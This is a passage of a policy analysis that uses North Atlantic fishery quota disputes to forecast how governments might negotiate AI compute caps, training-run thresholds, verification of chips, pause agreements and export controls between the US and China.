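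Neither body advises a yearly limit or has what ICES would need to calculate one. ICES works from an accepted aim, a danger line and yearly catch figures. Governments have agreed on no danger line for AI and do not report their computing power to a common body. They have not settled even the basic terms. Before the first US-China talks of 2026, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

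The uncertainty is also greater for AI. ICES bases its range for the 2025 mackerel stock on measurements, and the top of that range is almost twice the bottom. Gan uses 25% and 75% as alternative chances of an AI catastrophe, which differ by a factor of three and are both based on judgment.

Better advice could still achieve more for AI than it has for mackerel. Governments might limit AI out of self-interest if they accepted strong evidence that it endangered them, though the most convincing evidence might be a serious accident.

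### The state of coordination in December 2026

Governments have not agreed on any limit on computing power. The US and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries so far. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed.

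In July 2026, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because none yet existed. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that efforts to prevent harm needed time to catch up. Leaders of rival companies also called for restraint, but Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

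In November, Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan does not divide a total among countries as a fishery quota does, but a country that adopted it alone would still have to worry about its rivals.

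Gan's model supports this worry. He tested a similar delay and a monthly ceiling on risk in a leading country whose rival kept racing. Both rules lowered the risk from the leader's own AI but raised the risk to the world, because they slowed the leader late in development, when the rival could catch up with very capable systems of its own.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart official AI talks after a gap that Xiao called remarkable given the pace of AI development (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The two governments held the first round in September and, after a summit in Washington that month, announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the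 channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. Like the dialogue and the incident channel, the agreement concerns conduct, so there is no quantity to share. It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

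## What does the record predict for compute caps and for safety commitments?

So far, the US and China have made promises to each other about conduct, such as keeping humans involved in military decisions, and have not tried to divide anything. The states that fish the Northeast Atlantic have had the most success with promises about conduct. They have common rules for weighing fish and usually agree on a total catch, but they rarely agree on shares.

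The record of fishery quota disputes suggests what governments negotiating limits on AI would settle first and where they would get stuck. The odds given for each prediction are rough judgements based on a few fish stocks, and they assume that such negotiations take place.

### Four ways to divide a world total

A cap on the world's AI compute would need a sharing formula, and governments could choose among at least four criteria. Installed compute, the counterpart of track record in fisheries, would favour countries that have already built the most. Parity would give the leading powers equal shares, like the shares Norway and Russia have in cod. Economic size would favour rich countries, and population would favour India and China.

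Countries could dispute even installed compute, because officials could count chips by owner or by location. The chips in an American company's Norwegian data centre would count toward the US share by owner but toward Norway's by location. Host countries would prefer counting by location, much as Iceland preferred a formula based on where the mackerel feed.

The available figures for national compute are limited. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of them, about 5.5%, to China. It traced 15.7 million to particular companies, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. These figures do not give a US total, but if American companies own nine-tenths of the 15.7 million, the US share is about 70%.

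The table compares four claimants, using that assumed US figure and rounded shares of world population and output. The parity column copies the cod deal by setting aside 14% for outsiders and splitting the rest equally.

| Claimant | AI chips | Parity | Population | Economic size | Largest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% (assumed) | 43% | 4% | 26% | 70% |
| China | 6% | 43% | 17% | 17% | 43% |
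| European Union | No estimate | Part of the 14% | 5% | 18% | 18% |
| India | No estimate | Part of the 14% | 18% | 4% | 18% |
| Total | | | | | 149% |

If each of the four claims a share by the criterion that suits it best, their claims add up to 149% of the cap, before counting any other country. To fit under the cap, the four would have to give up about a third of what they claimed. The mackerel claims for 2026 came to 130%. The compute claims would still exceed the cap, at 105%, if the US asked only for its 26% share of the world economy instead of the figure assumed here.

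If every government applied the same criterion, their shares would add up to 100%. Claims exceed that total because governments use different criteria and readily switch between them. For mackerel, the Norwegian government insists on a clear link between a state's share and how long the fish spend in that state's waters. For blue whiting, Norway keeps to the share it agreed in 2005, while the EU uses a joint report on where the fish are to claim more.

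Under a cap of 20.2 million chips, China's 43% would be 8.7 million, nearly eight times what it has now. The US would have to cut its chips from about 14.1 million to 8.7 million. Giving both countries equal shares without cutting the US total would require a cap of about 33 million, 63% above the present number of chips. A looser cap would make the shares easier to settle but would also allow more of the development that governments wanted to limit.

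The Norwegian government says that the four parties to the 2025 mackerel deal had to set the higher total of 299,010 tonnes to reach agreement. The total used for the 2014 deal was apparently over a fifth above the maximum that ICES advised. If governments agree on national shares of compute, there is perhaps a two-in-three chance that they will do it by setting a looser cap than their own expert advisers recommend. A deal that divided a cap at or below the recommended level would count against this forecast. Norway and Russia followed the advice on cod exactly from 2022 to 2024, but they had settled their shares decades earlier.

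### What would happen at the talks?

Governments would probably agree on a total before they agreed on shares, with odds of about three in four if at least three governments are bargaining. All three disputed fish stocks fit this pattern. For 2026, the blue whiting states accepted a 41% cut in the total, in line with the scientific advice, although they had been arguing about shares for years.

If countries agreed on a total compute cap without dividing it into shares, the cap would not bind any particular country, so their separate national limits would probably add up to more than that total. The mackerel states seem to expect this in their own fishery. In an annex to their *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*, the four signatories asked ICES to test what would happen if catches exceeded its advice by 10%, 20% or 30% every year.

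A treaty that listed national percentages from the start would be evidence against the prediction. The US and China could agree on one if they negotiated alone, just as Norway and Russia agreed at the outset to split cod equally. AI has no counterpart to the ICES advice on total catch, so governments might fail to agree even on a total.

A formula based on installed compute would also give countries a reason to buy chips before the baseline year used to set the shares. The Faroe Islands and Iceland both won larger mackerel shares after they raised their catches, although the fish had also moved. There is perhaps a three-in-five chance of a rush to build. The chance would be higher if a country could expand as freely as Iceland's fleet did, but China depends partly on chips that the US can withhold.

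A rush to buy chips before the baseline date would be hard to recognise, since AI companies are already buying them for commercial reasons. The clearest sign would be governments or companies stockpiling chips they did not use. If chip purchases kept to their earlier trend between the announcement of a baseline and the baseline date, the prediction of a rush would be wrong. Negotiators could avoid the problem by choosing a baseline year that had already passed. The EU based its 1983 quotas on past catches in this way, though Ireland objected.

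A sharing formula would then come under pressure as other countries caught up. If a country outside the deal came to own a tenth of the world's AI chips, there would be roughly an 80% chance that the signatories would have to renegotiate the formula or lose it within five years. Iceland's entry into the fishery did this to the mackerel agreement, and Brexit did it again.

Countries may dispute agreed shares even without a newcomer. In 2005, the EU, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed to set aside some blue whiting for Russia and Greenland and divide the rest. The EU later used a report on where the fish were to demand more. The Faroe Islands and Iceland then raised their claims too, and after Brexit the UK adopted the EU's higher percentage. A compute cap would need an inventory of the world's chips, which a government could likewise use to demand a larger share.

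Governments also reopen formulas that still work. In December 2025, Norway and the EU divided the year's catch in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway, Denmark and Sweden. The European Commission's *Agreed Record of Conclusions of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives Norway 52 of the 1,596 tonnes of cod. It also records Norway's statement that the arrangement was "greatly imbalanced" against it and that it would seek shares closer to zonal attachment.

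The cod deal is the best evidence against this prediction. Norway and Russia brought Iceland in with a small quota in 1999 and kept their own equal split. A compute formula with a reserve large enough for new entrants might also last. North Sea herring is a more mixed case. The EU, Norway and the UK kept their agreement while changing its formula, but the talks ran from April 2023 to December 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom*.

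Changing what officials count could also reopen disputes over shares. On the Flemish Cap, a fishing ground east of Newfoundland, an international commission limits shrimp fishing by the number of days boats spend at sea. The Norwegian government reports that in 2022 Norway and the EU proposed switching to limits on tonnage, and other members welcomed the idea. A year later, Canada, the US, France and Russia each proposed their own way to convert days into tonnes, and the members could not agree. A switch from counting chips to counting operations would be just as hard to negotiate, since it would favour countries with the fastest chips.

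### Could countries trade their allowances?

Under a cap-and-trade system, an authority issues a fixed number of allowances each year, and the holders may buy and sell them. Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes such a system for AI companies to make AI more efficient, cut its emissions and help universities and smaller companies compete. The proposal is not mainly meant to prevent dangerous AI, and it does not divide compute among countries.

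Two common ways to hand out free allowances are grandfathering and benchmarking. Grandfathering multiplies a company's past use by a factor between 0 and 1. If the factor is 0.8, a company that used 100 units in the baseline period gets 80, and one that first raised its use to 150 gets 120. This gives companies an incentive to raise their use early, just as track record gives fishing states an incentive to raise their catch. Benchmarking bases allowances on a company's current output and an efficiency standard. It doesn't reward past use, but it can't guarantee a fixed total because output has no ceiling.

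Trading could still help once countries had agreed on shares, because a country with spare allowances could sell them. The mackerel states already exchange quota for other benefits, as when the UK gained 5.19 percentage points in the 2025 deal. But trading would not settle how the allowances are first divided, and it could make that division harder to agree on, because a larger share would also be worth money.

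A cap on total compute would affect the public as well as developers. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses roughly 10^27 operations a year to answer its users' prompts, about as many as it takes to train one of the most advanced models. A country short of allowances might have to choose between serving users and training new models.

### One threshold for everyone

Governments could avoid dividing a total compute cap among countries by limiting the size of each training run. Scher and colleagues drafted such a treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models. The US and China would lead the governing council, and the parties could change the thresholds later.

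Other proposals set much higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which name a threshold: the draft treaty, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column below assumes that the chips run nonstop at full speed, so a real project would need more of them.

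| Proposal | Ban above | Approval or licence above | H100 chips needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | About 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | About 1,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 120,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 120,000 |

The loosest ban allows 1,000 times as much computing power as the strictest. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, developers under the strictest ban would be able to match what the loosest allows today in just over six years. For comparison, the total mackerel catch that the four states set for 2026 was only 1.7 times the advised amount.

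The level of a ban also determines which countries it constrains. Scher and colleagues estimate that training China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Neither China nor the United States could train such a model again under a ban at 10^24, but both could under the other three proposals. In January 2026, Bornstein and Bedi estimated that the most advanced training runs used close to 10^27 FLOP, so a ban at that level would mainly stop the leading developers from going further.

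Countries would also still have unequal numbers of chips under an equal threshold. A country with a million H100s could complete about 86 runs of 10^24 FLOP a day, and a country with 100,000 about nine. Each run would be within the limit, but the first country could try ten times as many ideas.

The harder dispute would probably be over existing models. Suppose one country has a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and its rival's best model took 10^25. If both accept a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, the first country can keep using its stronger model and the second can't train an equal. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, but the leader would still be improving the better model.

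The rival might ask for access to the stronger model, limits on its use, one last large training run, or a later starting date. Any of these requests would turn an equal rule into a negotiation over what each side gives up.

Both sides could feel they were losing. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", since the US could no longer build on it. They also estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Their ban might last for decades, so China could see it as turning a short US lead into a lasting one.

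The closest equivalent in fishing is a complete ban, which gives every state the same quota of zero. States have agreed on several such bans. Norway and Russia closed their capelin fishery in the Barents Sea for 2026. The states fishing for shrimp off Newfoundland at first refused to cut quotas as far as scientists advised, then agreed to a ban in 2014 after the stock had shrunk further.

But a ban on fishing for redfish in the Irminger Sea, between Iceland and Greenland, has not stopped the fishing. Russia was the only NEAFC member to vote against extending the ban for 2025 to 2027, and it then objected, so the ban does not bind Russian boats. The Norwegian government reports that Russia set itself a very high quota and that the 2025 catch was well above the scientific advice.

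If governments adopt a binding limit on compute, there is about a three in four chance that the first one will be a uniform threshold rather than a set of national quotas. The fishing bans support this only weakly, because governments usually agreed to them when a stock was in poor condition and there was little left to divide. The stronger reason is that a uniform threshold avoids the argument over which criteria to use for dividing quotas. The prediction would be wrong if a treaty with national quotas came first.

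There is also perhaps a two-in-three chance that the country with the weaker models would demand a concession over existing models. No fishing dispute tests this directly, since last year's catch does not make a fleet stronger this year. The prediction would be wrong if, while the US was ahead, China signed a ban on large training runs without asking for access, exemptions or a delay.

### The control agreement of 2022

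Safety commitments would not require governments to divide anything among themselves, and the fishing states have tried a similar kind of deal. In November 2022, Norway, the EU, the Faroe Islands, Greenland, Iceland and the UK agreed on common checks for landings of mackerel, herring, blue whiting and horse mackerel. The checks, set out in the European Commission's *Agreed Record of Conclusions of Fisheries Consultations* (2022), apply to landings of more than 10 tonnes.

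Under the agreement, plants must weigh fresh fish before they sort or process it. They may deduct no more than 2% for water if the fish is for people to eat, and nothing if it is for fishmeal or oil. Inspectors should fully check at least 5% of landings and 7.5% of the tonnage. Plants that weigh more than 3,000 tonnes a year must film the landing and weighing, and officials must have live access to the weighing data. The delegations agreed to apply these rules by 1 January 2026.

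They reached this agreement while still arguing about shares. Agence Europe reported it alongside the catch limits for 2023. For that year, the states accepted the scientific advice for all three disputed stocks but had no complete sharing deal for any of them. The mackerel quotas they then declared for 2023 came to 1.19 million tonnes, 52% above the total they had accepted.

The checks were easier partly because some of them described what the industry was already doing. Fiskeridirektoratet's *Forslag til endringer i forskrift om prøvetaking av industrifangster ved landing* (2025), a consultation paper from Norway's fisheries directorate, explains how the parties wrote the rules for draining water from fish before weighing. In March 2019, their experts visited five plants in Iceland that all used similar rotating drums. The table compares those drums with the limits in the agreement.

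| Feature of the drum | Icelandic plants in 2019 | Limit in the 2022 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 1.27 metres | 1.7 metres |
| Length | 5.5 metres | 11 metres |
| Turns per minute | 22 to 28 | 28 |
| Size of holes | 10 millimetres | 10 millimetres |
| Open area | About 42% | 45% |

The Icelandic plants already met every limit before it was agreed. The agreement also took no quota from any state, and every honest fleet gains when its competitors weigh their fish properly. But it did little to reduce overfishing, because most of the excess catch came from openly declared quotas.

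### Did the states apply it on time?

At least one state did not apply it in full. Norway had some of the checks in place by September 2025 and planned to introduce the drainage rules on 1 January 2026. But it adopted its automatic weighing rules only in February 2026, and they take effect for these fisheries on 1 January 2027, a year late (Fiskeridirektoratet, 2026). In slides for a fishers' sales organisation, Fiskeridirektoratet (2026) said that the new rules meet the agreement's requirements for weighing systems.

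Even that date may be optimistic. The fish processor Pelagia, which leads the industry's development project, expected the two pilot systems to be ready in early 2027 and thought every other plant would need an exemption, probably for one to three years. The directorate recommended a narrower scheme, under which some plants could go without the required log of changes to their scales until the start of 2030. In the same consultation, the herring fishers' sales organisation still described cameras at landing sites as a future requirement.

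No public record seems to show whether the other five parties met the deadline. Two weeks before it, Norway and the EU were still stressing the importance of "timely and effective implementation" and were in talks to revise the agreement. Scotland went further than the 2022 text on electronic monitoring, which the six parties had agreed only to test. The Scottish Government's *United Kingdom and Norway* describes a requirement, from 7 March 2026, for electronic monitoring on boats that fish for these species in Scottish waters. The UK and Norway also noted that each party might choose its own monitoring methods.

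The agreement has still been useful. It replaced a 2020 arrangement among the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands, so the number of parties doubled in under three years. The EU, Norway and the UK have since extended it to North Sea herring. Russia, which catches three of the four species, is not a party, but the checks apply to any large catch landed in the parties' ports.

This record supports three predictions about AI. The first is that the US and China will agree on common rules for testing models or reporting incidents before they agree on any limit on computing power. The probability is about 85%, partly because they have already announced a channel for reporting incidents. The prediction would be wrong if they signed a compute limit first.

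There is also about a 70% chance that the first common testing rules would mostly write down what the leading companies already do. Rules that forced those companies to change how they develop or release models would count against this forecast. The drainage rules are only one part of the fisheries agreement, and Norway's trouble with the weighing rules shows that other parts required real changes.

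Finally, at least one of the main parties would probably apply the rules after the agreed date or only in part. The odds are again about 70%, although the firm evidence comes from a single country. Norway's weighing rules will take effect nearly eight years after the experts visited Iceland. By comparison, two rivals in the main example of Gan's model could sustain a pause in AI development for less than two years.

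### Would testing and pauses be as easy?

Common rules can burden some parties much more than others. In Norway, a small fish plant may need the same kind of weighing scale as a large one but has less income to pay for it. The directorate therefore recommended letting plants that handle less than 15 million kroner of fish a year apply for exemptions. An association of small coastal fishers worried that high costs would close local plants, while the seafood producers' body Sjømat Norge opposed size-based exemptions as unfair to larger companies.

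Safety tests raise the same problem, because a small developer has to spread the cost over less revenue. Governments could exempt small developers as long as only large ones can build dangerous models. But the computing power needed for a given capability falls over time, so an exemption that is safe one year might not be safe a few years later.

Testing also burdens the leader and the follower differently, because the leader reaches each new level first and so has to delay first. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and each wait lasts about three months, the longest that Amodei proposed. If both developers wait at each new level, the gap stays at six months. If the follower skips its waits, the gap shrinks to three months after the first round and closes after the second.

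The leader would have to give up those three months before it knew whether the follower would do the same, so it would want firm assurance that the follower would wait too. The fish plants avoid this problem because they can all install their scales by the same date. A waiting rule therefore depends much more on verification than a rule about weighing fish does.

A complete pause would put more of the burden on the follower. The leader could keep earning money from the strongest models, while the follower would lose its chance to catch up. The leader would still worry that the follower was working in secret. Each would therefore have a reason to reject a pause, even if both thought it would make them safer.

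The fishing record helps only a little here. Norway and Russia share the capelin 60 to 40, so both lose catch when the fishery closes, and they have kept it closed. Russia probably loses most from the Irminger Sea ban, given the quota it sets for itself, and it rejected the ban. With so few cases, there is perhaps a three-in-five chance that governments would agree on testing and reporting years before agreeing on a pause or a waiting rule. If the US and China signed a pause at about the same time as their first testing rules, and kept to it when one of them was clearly losing more, that would count strongly against this prediction.

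Politics can also interrupt cooperation on conduct for reasons unrelated to the burden it places on countries. NEAFC's control committee has not met formally since 2023 because of Russia's war in Ukraine. In 2025, most members refused to meet Russia in the commission's smaller working groups, and Russia has objected to measures it had no chance to discuss. The first US-China talks on AI also lapsed for political reasons, after the US government changed.

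## Could verification, trade penalties or certification hold an AI agreement together?

The states that fish mackerel openly kept setting quotas that together exceeded the scientific advice. ICES published the combined total every year, so inspectors could not have revealed anything new.

An AI agreement would need inspectors more than a fishery agreement does, because a country could train a banned model in secret. But the mackerel quotas suggest that discovering a breach is not enough. The other parties must also be able and willing to respond in a way that leaves the offender worse off than if it had complied.

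### What would inspectors check?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, checking how known chips are used, and finding undeclared chips.

New chips are comparatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

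At a monitored data centre, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of the operator's declared work to see whether the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these checks to be sufficient, mainly because inspectors could always shut down the whole site if doubts remained.

Rivals may not trust each other's monitoring equipment, however. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre's chips and the outside world, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would give inspectors evidence of how an operator had used the chips, but they would still have to work out whether that use broke the rules. The method does not help inspectors find undeclared chips.

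Finding those chips is the hardest task. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. Detection is much less reliable below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the estimate rests on a single analysis of public information and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

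Whether being able to detect 10,000 chips is enough depends on the limit that governments choose. Running at full speed, that many H100s would need a little over a day to reach 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed limit on training runs, and more than three years to reach 10^27, the loosest. Satellites could therefore do much more to enforce a loose limit than a strict one. Detection would also become harder each time governments lowered the limit to keep up with better algorithms.

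Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even after investigators traced most chips to their owners, about a million would remain unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. But if every new chip went straight to a monitored data centre, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

Tracking chips would not reveal research that needs very few of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with a research ban. For example, governments could station auditors inside AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They could also reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has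 paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, few enough for inspectors to monitor. This small number would help inspectors less if AI systems took over most of the research, since they are easy to copy. But inspectors could watch AI systems more closely than they could lawfully watch people.

A right to inspect helps little if nobody uses it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and that state cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever done so. Similarly, the EU has only once used its powers against countries that overfish.

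Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should happen after someone discovers a violation, or how the US and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### When is monitoring worth its cost?

Gan's model of a pause includes a threat to restart development if the other side breaks the agreement. Whether this threat works depends on how much each government values the possible outcomes. In the main example, Gan uses illustrative values in which survival is worth 1 to a country and control over advanced AI is worth 4 more.

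| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and its rival does not respond | 20% | All | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both advance | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

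Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Advancing is worth 3.2 rather than the 2.5 from pausing if the rival pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the rival advances. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

Monitoring lowers the value of cheating. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if it is caught in time, because a race follows, and 3.2 if it isn't. If p is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) on average. This equals the 2.5 from cooperating when p is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if a secret project has about a two-in-three chance of not being caught in time.

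Inspectors catch a cheat "in time" if they find the secret project before it overtakes the paused leader. As both countries add computing power, inspectors have less time and have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance of doing so, which costs more. In the example, each country's cost is about 10.3 divided by the number of months the rival would need to catch up.

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so it will not pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The table shows when monitoring costs more than that.

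| Month of the pause | Months the rival needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

This is why cooperation ends after 18.9 months in the example. By then the rival would need only 6.9 months to catch up and the cost has reached 1.5, although neither country has broken the agreement and the gap between their models has not changed.

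The two governments could make the pause last longer, for example by committing to the same safety research and letting inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. If the 10% risk in the example falls by the same proportion, cooperation becomes worth 2.6, cheating becomes less tempting, and the pause can last 25.5 months. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit is 31.8 months for a different reason. After that, a secret project could no longer catch up before the planned end of the 36-month pause.

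The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than any of these periods. Gan's dates depend on values he chose, so a five-year pause might still work if monitoring became much cheaper or governments saw a greater benefit in cooperating.

The pause is shorter when countries respond slowly to a breach. If a country needs one month to restart its own development after discovering a breach, cooperation lasts only 14.8 months, and if it needs two, cooperation lasts 10.9 months. The EU took about five months to ban Faroese fish, and by Gan's formula, cooperation would be worthwhile for less than a month with a delay that long.

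The threat to restart must also be believable. In the main example, a country that discovers a breach prefers racing, worth 1.0, to waiting, worth 0.6. But if it thought a race was likely to end in catastrophe, it might rather let its rival go ahead. Gan tested a much more dangerous race, with an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader's threat then became believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research had lowered that risk, and cooperation stopped being worthwhile after 10.4 months. A government that is very afraid of AI may therefore find it harder to deter a rival.

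A government might also want a better chance of catching a breach in time than the 32% that makes cheating unprofitable. By the same formula, a 90% chance would cost about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country gains by cooperating.

Even good monitoring wouldn't guarantee cooperation in Gan's model. If each country expects the other to advance, neither gains by pausing alone. The mackerel states have been in a similar position for most years since 2010. Each expected the others to set large quotas, so knowing the exact size of those quotas gave none a reason to cut its own.

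### Could chip exports serve as a penalty?

The US has leverage over China as a seller of AI chips, whereas the EU had leverage over the Faroe Islands as a buyer. Nvidia and other American companies design the leading AI chips, and Chinese companies produce far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up.

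The US began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the controls as an attempt to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries.

The US has since loosened the controls and tightened them again. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces them, began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. By 11 May, it had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and similar chips to buyers with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The head of BIS reportedly pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (The Information's *U.S.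 Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in its third quarter but then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). On 15 November, BIS (2026) issued its rule on overseas data centres to stop companies from evading the controls by using advanced chips remotely. Five days later, Bessent said no further restrictions on older chips were needed. By the end of the month, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett was saying the US would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026).

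Export controls on chips seem to slow China's AI companies. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. But *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China despite the restrictions, roughly the power that 1.5 million H100s would use.

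Over time, chip export controls may weaken the leverage they depend on. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that they have made China's push for its own chip industry more urgent and unified.

Chip controls designed to hold back a rival would be hard to use as a penalty for breaking an AI agreement. A penalty works only if the other side can escape it by complying. The EU lifted its ban after the Faroe Islands lowered their herring quota, but China cannot end the chip controls by limiting its AI development, because no agreement links the two. Russia has a similar reason to doubt that fishing less would end the measures against it. The US also already refuses to sell China many of the chips it could threaten to withhold.

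The US could instead offer to relax the controls in exchange for a verified limit on AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a US choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and expects a policy somewhere in between. But Gan's model helps explain a drawback of trading chips for restraint. A follower with more computing power can catch up faster, so the leader would have less time to respond to a breach. Sending the chips only to monitored data centres would reduce this problem.

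Keeping the chip controls also has drawbacks. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity increases the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to 13.3, which helps the agreement a little. But the follower has less reason to cooperate if it expects the leader to win most of the control in a race. If the leader's expected share of control were 55% instead of half, cooperation would last 10.8 months instead of 18.9. Chip controls could therefore make it easier to respond to a Chinese breach but make China less willing to keep the agreement.

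Trade penalties would also be one-sided if only the US could withhold the chips. A Chinese government that feared an American breach would need some way to respond, such as resuming its own AI development. The cod agreement between Norway and Russia has lasted partly because each country can hurt the other by leaving.

Chip export controls may be more useful to an agreement for testing inspection methods. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten ways to check where exported chips are, who is using them and what for. They think governments could introduce each in about a year. In one, trusted servers send a signal to a chip and time its reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.

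Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and much less intrusive than site visits. They suggest that experience with export controls could help governments monitor a future AI agreement. But China might distrust methods the US developed to enforce controls against it, so the two countries would probably have to redesign them together.

Export controls might still support an agreement. If China accepted a verified limit on training in exchange for chips, and kept to it even while making enough chips of its own, that would be strong evidence that controls designed for rivalry can also support cooperation.

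### Would anyone demand a safety label for AI?

Supermarkets could refuse mackerel because they had other fish to sell. A company that wants the most capable AI model has only a few suppliers, so it would find it harder to refuse a model that lacked a safety label. The customers most likely to insist on a label are those that would have to pay for the damage if a model failed, such as banks, hospitals and their insurers. Governments could also require a label on the AI systems they buy.

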